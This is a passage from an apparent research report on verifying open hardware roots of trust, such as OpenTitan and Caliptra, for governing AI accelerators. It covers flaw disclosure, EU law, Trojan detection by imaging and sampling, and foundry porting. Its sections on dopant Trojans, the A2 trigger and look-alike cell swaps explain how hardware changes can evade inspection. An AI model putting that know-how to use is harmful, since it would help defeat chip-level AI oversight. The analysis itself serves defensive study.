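MacDonald and colleagues withheld identifying details of all their new findings while the projects prepared fixes and coordinated disclosure, citing the permanence of ROM and RTL flaws. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the paper whether the five Earl Grey flaws are in chips already sold. But anyone can repeat the scan for $146 and will probably find some of the flaws, so withholding the details delays attackers for only a limited time.

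An open project also discloses flaws when it fixes them, because the fix appears in the public code. MacDonald and colleagues collected their 34 known bugs by reviewing 295 public changes to Caliptra. Only five of the bugs had published security advisories, and at least eight of the other 29 were in the boot ROM. Someone who owned a chip with the older ROM could make the same list. Maintainers could prepare sensitive fixes in private and release them with the next chip, but until then reviewers would be reading code that differed from the real design.

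### What updates and replacement can repair

Many of Caliptra's known flaws are in firmware that a manufacturer can update. One of the most serious let an attacker bypass Caliptra's check on new firmware for the start-up controller. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) rates it 7.2, credits Nvidia's offensive security team with finding it, and lists firmware versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 as fixed. It scored higher than the flaw in the ROM, but an update can remove it.

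Repairing firmware can also make a permanent flaw harder to exploit. The ROM attack needs a compromised start-up controller, and attackers might have been able to compromise it through the firmware flaw. Fixing that flaw would close this route, but it would stay closed only if someone also advanced the version counter that blocks old firmware.

Firmware updates can reach fairly old chips. According to a CHIPS Alliance compatibility table, Caliptra's version 1.2 firmware runs on chips with version 1.0 RTL and ROM. But some flaws are in both the firmware and the ROM, and an update to an existing chip fixes only the firmware. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11836* describes a minor example, in which the check that unlocks a chip for debugging could accept permission issued for a different chip.

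Designers can prepare for this by moving code out of the ROM. Earl Grey's ROM has the narrow job of verifying the next boot stage, which is updatable and handles tasks such as transferring the chip to a new owner. But this gives whoever signs the updates more control over the chip's behaviour.

If no update helps, the flawed chips have to be replaced or trusted less. An inspector could refuse all attestations from the flawed ROM version, but that would be drastic if most of a country's accelerators used it. It would be more practical to replace the chips in stages, starting with those that do the most sensitive work, while the rest get shorter licences and more physical inspections. Going by Petrie and Aarne's estimate for new accelerators, this might take roughly four to eight years. A separate guarantee processor on a replaceable card would be much quicker to swap, which partly makes up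 for its being easier to remove.

### What European law requires of an open project

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) legally requires some of these practices for hardware and software on the EU market. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the others begin on 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day.

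The Act puts most of the burden on manufacturers. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers must generally support a product for at least five years. Organisations that maintain open-source products for commercial use but aren't manufacturers count as "stewards" and have lighter duties. GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024) says a steward must document a cybersecurity policy, notify the authorities when it learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its project, and encourage developers to share information about flaws.

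lowRISC describes itself as a steward. The wording in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, an online copy of the law, refers to free and open-source software, so lowRISC's status as a publisher of chip designs seems to rest on a broad reading of that term. As a steward, lowRISC doesn't need the CE mark or an outside assessment of its repositories. Authorities can still order it to correct failures, according to OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*, though a compliance vendor's guide, Sorena's *FAQ item index*, says stewards are exempt from the Act's fines.

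lowRISC has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. By its account of the European Commission's guidance, which isn't legally binding, the clock starts only when an initial assessment makes it reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw. Flaws that researchers find in a simulator, like MJOLNIR's, wouldn't normally trigger the duty. Nor would an owner who secretly used a flaw to evade AI rules, unless someone noticed.

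Another rule should help open designs more. It will require companies that build lowRISC's designs into their products to report any flaws they find in those designs to lowRISC and share their fixes. In Anderson's terms, this will add to the defenders' hours, because a company won't legally be able to keep a fix to itself while other users of the design remain exposed. lowRISC expects the rule to improve its designs continuously, but the first evidence will come only after the rule takes effect.

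The Act doesn't solve the problem of finished chips. lowRISC says manufacturers may keep selling chips designed before December 2027 without redesigning them if a documented risk assessment finds the protection adequate. It also says identical spare parts don't need a full new assessment. An operator could lawfully replace a broken chip with another that has the same ROM, so an agreement on AI chips would need its own rule about when a flawed version must be retired.

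The reporting rules could also cause friction between rival governments. lowRISC's warnings go to the EU's cybersecurity agency and to national response teams, so European authorities could learn of an exploited flaw in a shared governance block within a day. The Act doesn't entitle governments outside the EU to the same warning, even if their own accelerators contain the block.

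## How can an inspector tell that a finished chip matches the published design?

Reviewers can read a design's RTL, prove properties of it and scan it for flaws, but someone must also establish that the chip in the data centre follows the design. The equivalent check for software takes a second, and users rarely notice it. Checking a chip is slow and expensive, and the most practical way to see every transistor destroys the chip.

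### Why nobody can hash a chip

Andrew "bunnie" Huang builds open hardware and used to work in the chip industry, where he edited masks after tape-out. In his bunniestudios blog post *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, he concludes that open hardware is exactly as trustworthy as closed hardware, because he has no inherent reason to trust either.

His argument starts from why people trust open software. Hardly anyone reads the source code of the programs they use, so they rely on experts who do. Hashes let users check that they have the program the experts reviewed. Anyone can rebuild it from the reviewed source and confirm that its hash matches the published one, and a user's computer can hash its own copy just before running it.

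Chips have no equivalent of this. After an inspector examines a chip in a laboratory, it passes through packagers, couriers, customs officers and warehouses, and anyone handling it could swap it. Huang points out that an attacker could even buy a product, tamper with it and return it to the seller, who would sell it to the next customer. In *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, a talk based on work with Sean Cross and Tom Marble, he says that where a check happens matters more than when. Unlike software, a chip usually can't be checked where it runs. The flaw in Caliptra's boot ROM was a small example of the same problem.

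Publishing more of the design doesn't remove this gap. Huang argues that even a processor's complete mask set would mean little unless people could compare it with the processor they own without destroying it. Attestation can't replace that comparison because the chip computes the firmware hashes itself, so an altered chip could run one version of the firmware and report the hash of another.

Huang's compromise is to use an FPGA, because the file that sets its logic can be hashed like any other software. The tools can also put the logic in different places each time, so an attacker who builds a Trojan into the silicon can't predict which cells will handle the secret key. But FPGAs are expensive, and Huang chose one from Xilinx's 7-Series, whose file encryption Ender and colleagues later broke. The broken encryption may be tolerable for Huang's users, who own their devices and want to protect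 their own secrets, but it makes the chip a poor fit for a governance block, where the owner is the likely attacker.

### Two Trojans designed to escape notice

Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly, so manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants. A transistor works because of how two types of dopant are arranged in it. In 2013 Georg Becker and three colleagues showed that using the wrong type in a few transistors can hold a circuit's output permanently at 0 or 1 without changing the wires or the transistors' outlines.

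Their main example was the random number generator in Intel's processors. In simplified form, it encrypts a 128-bit internal number *c* with a 128-bit key *K* and outputs the result:

r = AES_K(c)

Normally nobody can predict *K* or *c*. The Trojan fixes all of *K* and most of *c* at values the attacker knows, leaving perhaps 32 random bits. That allows only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible outputs, and a computer can try them all. The outputs still pass statistical tests, as do those of a rigged noise source that encrypts a simple count. The generator's built-in self-test compares a 32-bit checksum with the correct one, but an attacker can pass it by trying different fixed values until one set gives the right checksum.

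Becker's team worked from published descriptions and did not alter a real Intel chip. Someone who made such an alteration to a governance block that generated its own device secret could guess the secret and impersonate the chip.

Sources disagree about whether an inspector could see the change. Huang (2023) writes in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* that it would be invisible to electron microscopes, advanced X-ray methods and infrared light. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay from a blockchain and secure-hardware research group, says that destructive methods have detected such Trojans. Both can be right. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that special electron-microscope techniques can make dopants visible, but they expect covering a whole chip evenly to be costly and difficult.

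The second Trojan, A2, which a University of Michigan team presented in 2016, hides its trigger. The trigger uses a small capacitor attached to a wire that rarely changes value in normal use. Each change adds a little charge, which soon leaks away. If a malicious program makes the wire change repeatedly, the capacitor charges faster than it leaks, and at a certain voltage it flips one chosen bit. The Michigan team manufactured a processor in which this attack gave an ordinary program full privileges. In a governance block, the bit could be the one that marks a licence as valid.

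Tests are unlikely to trigger A2 by accident, because they would have to make the right wire switch fast enough for long enough. A digital circuit that recognises one secret 64-bit number needs more than 100 gates, or over 400 transistors, according to Flashbots, but A2 needs only a capacitor and a handful of transistors. These parts still take up space that the layout assigns to something else, so a detailed image should reveal them. Designers can also make A2 harder to insert, and *T-TER* (2019) proposes routing a chip's wires so that tampering leaves evidence.

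### What the main methods can show

| Method | What it shows | What it needs | The chip afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional and electrical tests | Behaviour, but no shapes | Ordinary test equipment | Works |
| Electron microscopy | Individual transistors and connections | A microscope that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and many hours of skilled work | Destroyed |
| Ordinary X-ray | The size of the silicon and the wires that join it to its package | A common X-ray machine | Works |
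| X-ray ptychography | The pattern of transistors | A light source the size of a building | Works |
| Infrared through the back | Features of about a micrometre | A modified camera, a lamp and a package that exposes the silicon | Works |

Factories already run functional tests on every chip. These tests are good at finding a Trojan that is always active and changes the chip's outputs but, like simulation, they can easily miss one activated by a rare trigger. Imaging is good at finding Trojans with triggers, because a trigger needs extra circuitry, which takes up space. An inspector who uses both methods can catch many Trojans that either would miss alone. The dopant Trojan and A2 are worrying because they partly defeat this combination. The dopant Trojan is always active but produces plausible outputs, and A2 has a trigger but uses hardly any circuitry.

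Electron microscopes can resolve the transistors in even the newest chips, but they image only surfaces, so a laboratory has to take the chip apart layer by layer, as in reverse engineering. This destroys the chip, and Flashbots points out that the images are then hard to tie to that particular chip, so a dishonest inspector could frame a manufacturer with pictures of something else.

Ptychography reconstructs a chip's structure from how it scatters a very intense X-ray beam, without destroying the chip. Only a few facilities, such as the Swiss Light Source, can produce a suitable beam. Huang notes that the chip also has to travel there and back, and a courier could swap it on either trip.

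### Infrared inspection

Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared light with wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors respond weakly to this light, but manufacturers add a filter that blocks it. Huang removes the filter from a consumer camera, shines infrared light through the back of a chip and photographs the reflection from the metal closest to the transistors. The chip can stay on its circuit board. An industrial tool for similar imaging costs about a million dollars.

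The wavelength of the light limits how much detail the images can show. Each pixel in Huang's 2023 images covers between about 1.1 and 1.9 micrometres, while a typical logic gate made on a 28-nanometre process is 0.8 micrometres tall. Memory blocks and large circuits are clearly visible, but a region of logic appears only as a texture.

Huang wants to use self-tests for the details that infrared can't resolve. A Trojan could fake the results, but only with extra circuitry. That circuitry should become large enough to see if the test mixes enough of the chip's internal state into its answer. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nanometres, assuming the Trojan's gates sit close together.

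The equipment has improved since then. Each image from Huang's later machine covers a patch only 0.8 millimetres wide, but software described in bunniestudios' *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024) joins overlapping images into a picture of the whole chip. *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips* reports that a robot has cut scan time to minutes. At that speed, inspectors could plausibly scan every governance block instead of a sample.

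In May 2026 Huang applied the method to the Baochip-1x, a mostly open 22-nanometre chip that he helped design. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) explains how infrared imaging can rule out large hidden memories. A designer could add several kilobytes of memory that respond only to a secret sequence of commands. Without an image, this memory would be hard to detect, because software would almost never find it and it wouldn't noticeably change the chip's size or power use. In a governance block, it could hold firmware that attestation never measures.

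Every memory block is easy to see in an infrared image, so an inspector can count the blocks and compare the number with the RTL. The circuits at the edge of each block also show how many columns it has, but the rows are too thin to see. An extra row in one of the Baochip's memories would hold four 32-bit words, exactly enough for a copy of a 128-bit encryption key. Adding a row with the foundry's normal tools would noticeably enlarge the surrounding circuits. Huang thinks a scan would probably also catch a foundry insider who drew the row by hand, but he can't rule out that a very clever one could evade detection.

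Infrared light's wavelength limits how much detail the method can resolve, so each pixel would cover far more gates in a block on a 4-nanometre AI accelerator than in one with larger transistors. The method also needs the back of the silicon to be exposed, and FlexHEG's enclosure would cover it, so inspectors would have to scan the chip before sealing it. As Flashbots observes, later inspectors could check only that the seal was intact and would have to trust the first inspector about what was inside.

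### Comparing four chips with their layouts

The best public evidence on electron microscopy comes from a contest that Puschner and colleagues ran in 2023, using four chips made at process nodes from 90 to 28 nanometres. One team made small changes to the chips' layouts to simulate Trojans. The other team tried to find every difference between those layouts and electron-microscope images of the real chips, taken from the back.

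Dorschel and colleagues later tried a new method on the same images. Each design had six swapped cells, where a standard cell in the layout differed from the one on the chip. The table gives the results for these cells.

| Process | Found in 2023 | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found with the 2026 method | False alarms with the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
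| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The first three rows are encouraging because Puschner's team found all 18 swapped cells, and a person can check 136 false alarms in a reasonable time. At 28 nanometres, the team missed three of the six swaps and had the most false alarms. Six swaps are too few for a reliable detection rate, and the team that planted them did not specifically look for cells that resemble each other.

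The 2026 method uses only the vias in the picture, which are vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. It builds a pattern for each type of cell from up to 50 examples, keeping only the dots that appear in most of them. To compare two patterns, it lines them up and divides the number of matching vias by the total. For example, two versions of an OR gate have 16 vias between them, of which 12 match, so they score 0.75. A cell on the chip is suspicious if it fits another type's pattern better than the pattern for the type named in the layout.

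This method found all 24 swaps, but the test wasn't blind because the 2023 results were already public. It raised many false alarms at 65 nanometres because it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. For the 28-nanometre chip, the analysis took only about a day on a laptop and two to four hours of a person's time, not counting preparing and photographing the chip.

### Cells that look the same

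Dorschel and colleagues then asked which swaps a clever attacker would choose. They compared every pair of cells that have the same width but do different jobs, and found some with identical via patterns. The 28-nanometre library has five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries have one each, and the 65-nanometre library has only pairs that almost match. In most of the pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. For example, an inverter turns 1 into 0, while the buffer with the same via pattern keeps it as 1.

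To show the danger, the team designed a Trojan for Ibex, the processor in OpenTitan. Swapping two inverters and buffers in a 28-nanometre layout, or three similar gates at 65 nanometres, makes the check on a program's privileges always succeed. Any program could then read protected memory or bypass secure boot. The wiring stays the same because each pair of cells has its connections in the same places. Nobody manufactured the altered chips, but the team had images of nearly all the cells involved, so it could tell what an inspector would see.

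This Trojan is always active, so a test that tries to read protected memory without permission would expose it. In OpenTitan, an attacker would presumably also have to alter the second copy of Ibex that checks the first. A version with a secret trigger would be harder to catch by testing but would need many more swaps.

One cell of the pair in the 40-nanometre library supplies a constant 1 and the other a constant 0. Petrie's off-switch design puts the regulator's public key in the chip's wiring, and a manufacturer might well build the key from cells like these. An attacker could then swap cells to change the key without changing the image. Testing the chip with a genuine licence would help here too, since a chip with the wrong key would reject it.

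Better microscopes won't fully solve this problem, because the cells are almost the same shape. Dorschel and colleagues expect it to get worse in more advanced processes, although they studied only one library at 28 nanometres and none below that. Designers can avoid the problem by excluding the lookalike cells. When the team set its design tools not to use the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, the 28-nanometre Ibex became only 0.013 per cent larger, and its timing and power use changed by less than 0.05 per cent. An attacker can still insert an excluded cell, but it will no longer resemble the cell it replaces.

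An agreement on governance blocks could require this of every manufacturer. The requirement would not cover every Trojan, because Dorschel and colleagues considered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another. An image of the lowest layer also doesn't show how the upper layers connect the cells, so an inspector who suspects altered wiring has to photograph those layers too.

### Why the RTL isn't enough

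All these comparisons need a layout. The RTL describes what a chip should compute, while an image shows rows of cells and dots. An inspector can connect the two in three steps:

1. A tool proves that the netlist has the same logic as the published RTL.
2. Another tool checks that the shapes in the layout form the gates and wires in the netlist.
3. The inspector compares the layout with images of the chip.

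Someone with only the RTL can't complete any of these checks. If they synthesised their own netlist, every difference from the manufacturer's would look like a possible Trojan. They could in principle photograph all the layers, reverse-engineer the netlist and try to prove that it matches the RTL, but this takes much more work, and each mistake in reading the images would raise a false alarm. Comparing several chips with one another is easier, but it can't detect a Trojan that they all contain.

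Foundries' confidentiality agreements keep the layouts of modern chips secret. Flashbots suggests letting a small committee of verifiers see the layout and the design kit. The committee would publicly confirm that the layout follows from the netlist and that an image of the chip matches the layout. Others could then compare chips against that image. One honest member would be enough to expose a false claim, but the foundry would choose the members, which a rival government may not accept. A cryptographic proof could replace the committee and keep the layout secret, though it might take too much computation. The foundry could also object to the whole scheme, since an image that matches the layout reveals much of what the agreement protects.

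A chip made with an open design kit avoids this difficulty, and its older process also makes it easier to inspect. The basic gate in SkyWater's 130-nanometre library would cover about three pixels in Huang's sharpest 2023 image, while a gate at 28 nanometres can be smaller than one pixel. This is a good reason to make a simple root of trust as a separate chip on an old process, even though the separate chip would be slower and easier to remove from the accelerator.

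### How FlexHEG would oversee production

Nobody can check a chip completely and then use it, so Aarne and Petrie propose watching the factory as well. Cameras and representatives of each major bloc would monitor every production site. The manufacturing equipment might be locked so that it could make only the approved design unless an international official authorised a change. A separate organisation would test every guarantee processor, and chips would go to testing sites at random, in packaging that reveals tampering. Customers would also receive chips at random, so that an attacker couldn't arrange to buy a compromised batch.

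Inspectors would examine about one in 1,000 finished devices much more thoroughly, feeding each one unusual inputs, checking that it disables itself when tampered with, and photographing the chip in detail. Outside researchers could also obtain random samples, and authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, would earn rewards for defeating the process.

Aarne and Petrie argue that an attacker would have to get past several largely independent layers of defence. This is persuasive when the attacker tries to slip a bad batch into normal production, but less so when the attacker changes the layout file before the foundry makes the masks. Locked equipment would then produce the wrong design, observers would see nothing unusual, and random delivery wouldn't help because every chip would be altered. Tests might miss a well-hidden trigger, which would leave imaging as the only way to detect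 the change.

The layout is still a file at that point, however, so it can be hashed. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using a hash to protect the layout's submission to the foundry and keeping a record of every change. Inspectors could check the hash when the file arrives and again just before mask-making, so they could verify the layout as they would software until shortly before manufacturing.

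### What a random sample can catch

Suppose inspectors image a random share *p* of all chips and recognise an altered chip with probability *d* when they examine one. If an attacker has altered *n* chips, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

With one chip in 1,000 imaged, this gives the following results.

| Altered chips | Caught if imaging always works | Caught if imaging works half the time |
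|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% |

Aarne and Petrie give the same 63 per cent chance of getting caught for 1,000 altered chips. That figure is correct, but their footnote wrongly describes the formula as the probability that none of the altered chips is sampled. That probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

If 1,000 chips were altered, inspectors who imaged every device in the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by doing the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, on only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten, the chance would fall to 9.5 per cent.

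The column for imaging that works half the time fits the 28-nanometre result from 2023, but it assumes that failures are random, such as a blurred image. If inspectors miss a Trojan because two cells look identical, they will miss it in every chip, and a larger sample won't help. Excluding look-alike cells may therefore improve security more than imaging ten times as many chips.

Sampling works best against changes to the masks, which print the same pattern on every wafer. If all the chips are altered, one sample is enough to reveal any visible change. If only one standard 300-millimetre wafer is altered, it holds roughly 2,600 chips of 25 square millimetres, and the chance of catching at least one of them would still be about 93 per cent if imaging always worked. But the attacker could report most of that wafer as defective and slip only a few chips into the supply. This makes it important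 to follow another of Aarne and Petrie's rules, that failed devices should go to a trusted facility for destruction.

### When one altered chip is enough

Inspecting a modest sample of chips deters anyone who needs many altered ones. But someone trying to steal a model may need only one, and inspecting one chip in 1,000 would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time.

Destructive sampling is impractical when only a few chips have been altered. Even with perfect imaging, inspectors would have to destroy 26 per cent of all production to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten altered chips. If only one chip were altered, they would have to destroy 95 per cent of production for the same chance of catching it.

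Random delivery offers better protection against a dishonest factory. If the thief's company buys 1 per cent of the chips, it has only a 1 per cent chance of receiving the altered one. But random delivery doesn't stop an owner from opening or replacing a chip after it arrives. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie propose a register of devices, surprise visits, tamper-resistant cameras and logs of every period when a chip was switched off. A replacement chip would also need a secret key that the register recognised, so this check depends on nobody having kept a copy of the original chip's key.

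Infrared scans of every chip would help most when a single chip has a large alteration. If each scan had a 10 per cent chance of detecting a particular Trojan, scanning every chip would be 100 times as likely to catch one altered chip as perfect imaging of one chip in 1,000. The scans would have almost no chance of detecting a dopant change or a pair of swapped cells, however many chips the inspectors scanned.

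## Can different foundries make the same block?

Publishing a design lets several companies manufacture it, so governance blocks don't all have to come from one factory or one country. Google counts this among OpenTitan's advantages, since a customer can buy the chip, use several suppliers or manufacture its own. But two foundries that start from the same source code end up with different gates and layouts, and some of those differences affect security. A government that has checked one foundry's version therefore has to repeat part of the work for the other's.

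### Three meanings of "identical"

People who call two chips identical may mean that the chips come from the same RTL, that their gates compute the same function, or that they have the same layout.

Most of the block's RTL can go to any foundry unchanged, because RTL doesn't specify a particular foundry's gates. Anyone can check that two makers started from the same RTL by comparing hashes of the files, excluding the secret constants that each maker inserts.

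A block's gates will differ between foundries. If one foundry's library has a three-input gate that another's lacks, the synthesis tool will use that gate at the first foundry and two smaller gates at the second. The resulting netlists differ but can still implement the same function, giving the same output for every input.

Different foundries normally can't use the same layout for a block, because each foundry's process design kit has its own rules. Two foundries could share a layout if they ran the same process, for example under a licence, but both would then depend on the same confidential kit. If their processes differ, inspectors need a separate reference layout for each foundry's version.

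### How equivalence checking ties a netlist to its RTL

Equivalence checking is a way to prove that a netlist computes the same function as the RTL. The tool first pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist. Between registers there is only logic without memory, so a register's next value depends only on the current inputs and register values, written together as x. If f is the function that the RTL gives for a register and g is the netlist's, a solver looks for any x that makes

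f(x) ⊕ g(x) = 1

which would mean that the two disagree. If the solver proves that no such x exists for any register or output, and both circuits start in the same state, they will stay in step forever.

The proof covers every input, so it would expose a trigger that a malicious synthesis tool had added to the netlist, even one that responded only to a secret 64-bit number. If two foundries' netlists both match the published RTL, they also match each other, so nobody has to compare them directly. The proof relies on a description of what each cell in the foundry's library does, and someone must separately confirm that the cells' shapes match those descriptions. It also treats closed memories and analog circuits as black boxes, covering only the signals going in and out.

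For a security chip, the larger limitation is that the proof holds only if nobody disturbs the circuit. An equivalence check that allows for merged registers would have accepted the merge that weakened OpenTitan's flash-erase signal, because the merged circuit behaves like the original until someone injects a fault.

Masking can fail in a similar way. Suppose a circuit must multiply two secret bits, a and b, and has split each into two shares, so that a = a₀ ⊕ a₁ and b = b₀ ⊕ b₁. One share of the result might be

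c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ r ⊕ a₀b₁

where r is a fresh random bit. A tool could save a gate by rearranging this as

c₀ = a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁) ⊕ r

Both versions give the same c₀ for every input, so the equivalence check passes. But the rearranged circuit has a wire that carries b₀ ⊕ b₁, which is the secret b, and the circuit's power use can reveal b to an attacker.

### How synthesis damages safeguards

Fraunhofer AISEC studied this problem for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), using parts of OpenTitan among its examples. According to BSI's *Security Evaluation of Hardware Design Synthesis*, synthesis can weaken safeguards against physical attack or make them useless if engineers don't choose the optimisation settings carefully.

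In retiming, the tool moves registers to shorten the slowest paths through a circuit. Masked circuits often rely on registers to keep shares apart until it is safe to combine them. In a case study, Fraunhofer AISEC showed that retiming could make a masked version of the AES substitution step leak.

Fault protection conflicts more directly with optimisation because it relies on redundant circuits, which synthesis tools try to remove to make the chip smaller and cheaper. Fraunhofer used SYNFI to test how well protected modules detected faults when synthesised with different optimisation strategies, cell libraries and speed targets. Protection fell sharply as the target clock speed rose. The likely cause was parallel circuitry that the tool added to speed up slow paths, but the researchers found it hard to trace such effects to individual steps in commercial tools.

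Two foundries could therefore start from the same RTL, prove that their netlists are equivalent to it, and still make chips that differ in their resistance to laser attacks. Fraunhofer concludes that nobody can judge a chip's security from the RTL alone, and that only laboratory tests of the actual product can show whether its protection is adequate.

Makers could avoid some of the damage by agreeing on a maximum clock speed, turning off retiming for masked circuits and listing the registers that the tools must not merge. lowRISC's method of writing barriers into the RTL is more convenient, because the barriers go to every foundry with the source code, whereas each maker has to translate a list of settings for its own tools. Each maker would still need to check the resulting netlist.

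### What each maker has to redo

Porting OpenTitan to another foundry involves more than synthesis. lowRISC says that designing a chip around OpenTitan takes significant security expertise, and it sells a service that adapts the design to other foundries and processes, so it doesn't treat porting as routine.

| Part | What a new maker must do | What the public design supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Repeat synthesis, placement and routing, then confirm that every signal arrives in time | RTL |
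| Working memory and boot ROM | Build them from the foundry's own memory circuits | Sizes, interfaces and boot code |
| One-time-programmable memory | Obtain one for the process and write an adapter | Controller and simulation model |
| Flash memory | Obtain one for the process or store the firmware elsewhere | Controller and simulation model |
| Noise source, clocks, regulators and tamper sensors | Design or license them, then calibrate them | Specification and simulation models |
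| Vendor software | Write it for the new hardware | Reference firmware |

The second-to-last row covers what OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* calls the chip's "analog and security companion". A tamper sensor must respond to attacks but not to ordinary voltage variations, and the right threshold depends on the manufacturing process. Two makers could follow the same specification and still differ in how large a disturbance their sensors miss.

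The adapter for the one-time-programmable memory is a less obvious difference. According to documentation in Open Se Cura's code repository, each proprietary memory needs an adapter to translate between its own interface and OpenTitan's standard one. Software can then use the same controller with any of these memories. But the chip's stored secrets pass through the adapter, and each maker writes its own, so an audit of one maker's adapter does not cover another's.

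An earlier audit still saves a second maker a lot of work, because simulations and proofs of the shared RTL remain valid. The second maker has to repeat the equivalence check, the search for leaks and the fault analysis, because they depend on the netlist. It also has to repeat the attacks on real silicon. Fraunhofer's laboratory results for OpenTitan, for example, cover only the engineering samples and production chips it tested.

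Each foundry's chip would also need its own certificate. BSI recommends independent certification of the synthesised chip in particular, and lowRISC warns that certification takes considerable effort and specialised laboratories. A laboratory could probably reuse its review of the common source code.

### The ports so far

OpenTitan has reached production as a separate chip and as a block inside a larger one. Researchers have also adapted it to a third chip. All three projects changed other things besides the foundry.

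| Version | Maker or foundry | Process | Main changes | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earl Grey | Nuvoton | Not named in OpenTitan's timeline | The original separate chip | 20 months from frozen RTL to production |
| Research version | GlobalFoundries | 22 nm | No analog sensors, flash or one-time-programmable memory | Not reported |
| Darjeeling | Rivos | Not named in OpenTitan's timeline | New connections to a larger chip; no flash | 23 months from early release to provisioned chips |

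Earl Grey probably taped out around the middle of 2023, close to the June date for the RTL freeze. OpenTitan's timeline puts the tape-out in November 2023, but the text under that entry describes the early release of the integrated design. lowRISC's *Open Silicon Coalition Rapidly Develops Integrated Secure Execution Environment* (2023) announced that release on 13 November and dated it six months after the separate chip's tape-out. The first Chromebooks therefore went on sale roughly 33 months after tape-out, not the 28 that the timeline implies, unless the production chips came from a later tape-out.

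The research version shows how much a port can leave out. Ciani, Parisi and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential*, put Earl Grey's digital logic inside a larger chip designed for drones, robots and similar machines. They took it through layout with commercial tools, and it occupied 1.7 of the chip's 7.28 square millimetres. To do this without specialised memories and analog circuits, they made several substitutions:

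- They omitted the analog sensors and set the related inputs so that the logic would run without them.
- They replaced the noise source with a linear feedback shift register, a simple circuit whose whole output follows from its starting value.
- They replaced the one-time-programmable memory with read-only memory that already contained the keys.
- They fixed the life-cycle state at "Test-Unlocked", which leaves the debug port open.
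- They replaced the flash with ordinary memory, which the chip fills from an external flash chip before each secure boot, and added a route for writing to it directly.

Ciani and colleagues chose these substitutions for a research platform and say that a product would need the missing functions. This version would be useless as a governance block because the masks would print the same keys into every chip, an attacker could predict the random numbers, and the owner could load any program through the debug port. Yet this version uses most of Earl Grey's RTL and can complete a secure boot. A regulator therefore learns very little from a claim that a chip "contains OpenTitan" without a list of the changes.

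Darjeeling is better evidence that a company can adapt the design and keep its security functions. OpenTitan's datasheet describes a new mailbox for exchanging messages with the rest of the chip, a controller for moving data to and from it, and an extended key manager. Each company can also adapt the surrounding circuitry to its own chip. In October 2025 Rivos announced that it had provisioned the block during chip production, which is further than the research version got.

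The same datasheet lists the circuits that control access to test and debug functions as still under development. Either the datasheet is out of date or Rivos finished those circuits itself. If Rivos finished them, an auditor would need its version of the code, because an owner who could reopen the debug functions might bypass the chip's other protections.

The times in the table include more than the work of changing foundry. Earl Grey's 20 months include getting a new design to work for the first time, and Darjeeling's 23 include developing new blocks. A maker that took a proven Earl Grey to a second foundry could skip much of this, but would still have to prepare the analog circuits, wait for chips, test them and get them certified. One to two years seems plausible for such a move, though none of the three projects tried it.

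Earl Grey 2 will move to a different process and, according to OpenTitan, stay a similar size despite its extra features. It will show whether the project can repeat its work on another process, but because the logic is also changing, it won't be a clean comparison either.

### A separate chip or a block inside the accelerator

These costs favour a separate chip on a mature process. A block inside an accelerator has to use the accelerator's process, and someone has to port it again whenever that process changes. If four companies each moved to a new process every two years, keeping the block in all their accelerators would take 12 ports over six years. A separate chip made at three foundries would take only three ports, and all four companies could use it.

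More foundries can make a mature-process chip, and its designers can find suitable flash memory more easily. They can also choose a modest clock speed, which Fraunhofer's results suggest would help preserve protection against faults. A block inside an accelerator must be made by the accelerator's foundry, and publishing the block's RTL wouldn't give the accelerator a second manufacturer.

Petrie and Aarne nevertheless expect an integrated block to be more secure against tampering, because signals that never leave the chip would be much harder to alter. An integrated block is also on the same masks as the accelerator, so nobody can divert accelerators from the supply chain before a governance chip is attached. But it needs help from the accelerator's manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and older accelerators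 would begin to drop out of use only after that.

A chiplet could combine some of these advantages. Chiplets are separate pieces of silicon in one package, so a root of trust made on an older process could be very close to an accelerator made on a newer one. The makers of the root of trust could port it independently of the accelerator. Signals between the two would be harder to reach than those on a circuit board, but easier than those inside one piece of silicon.

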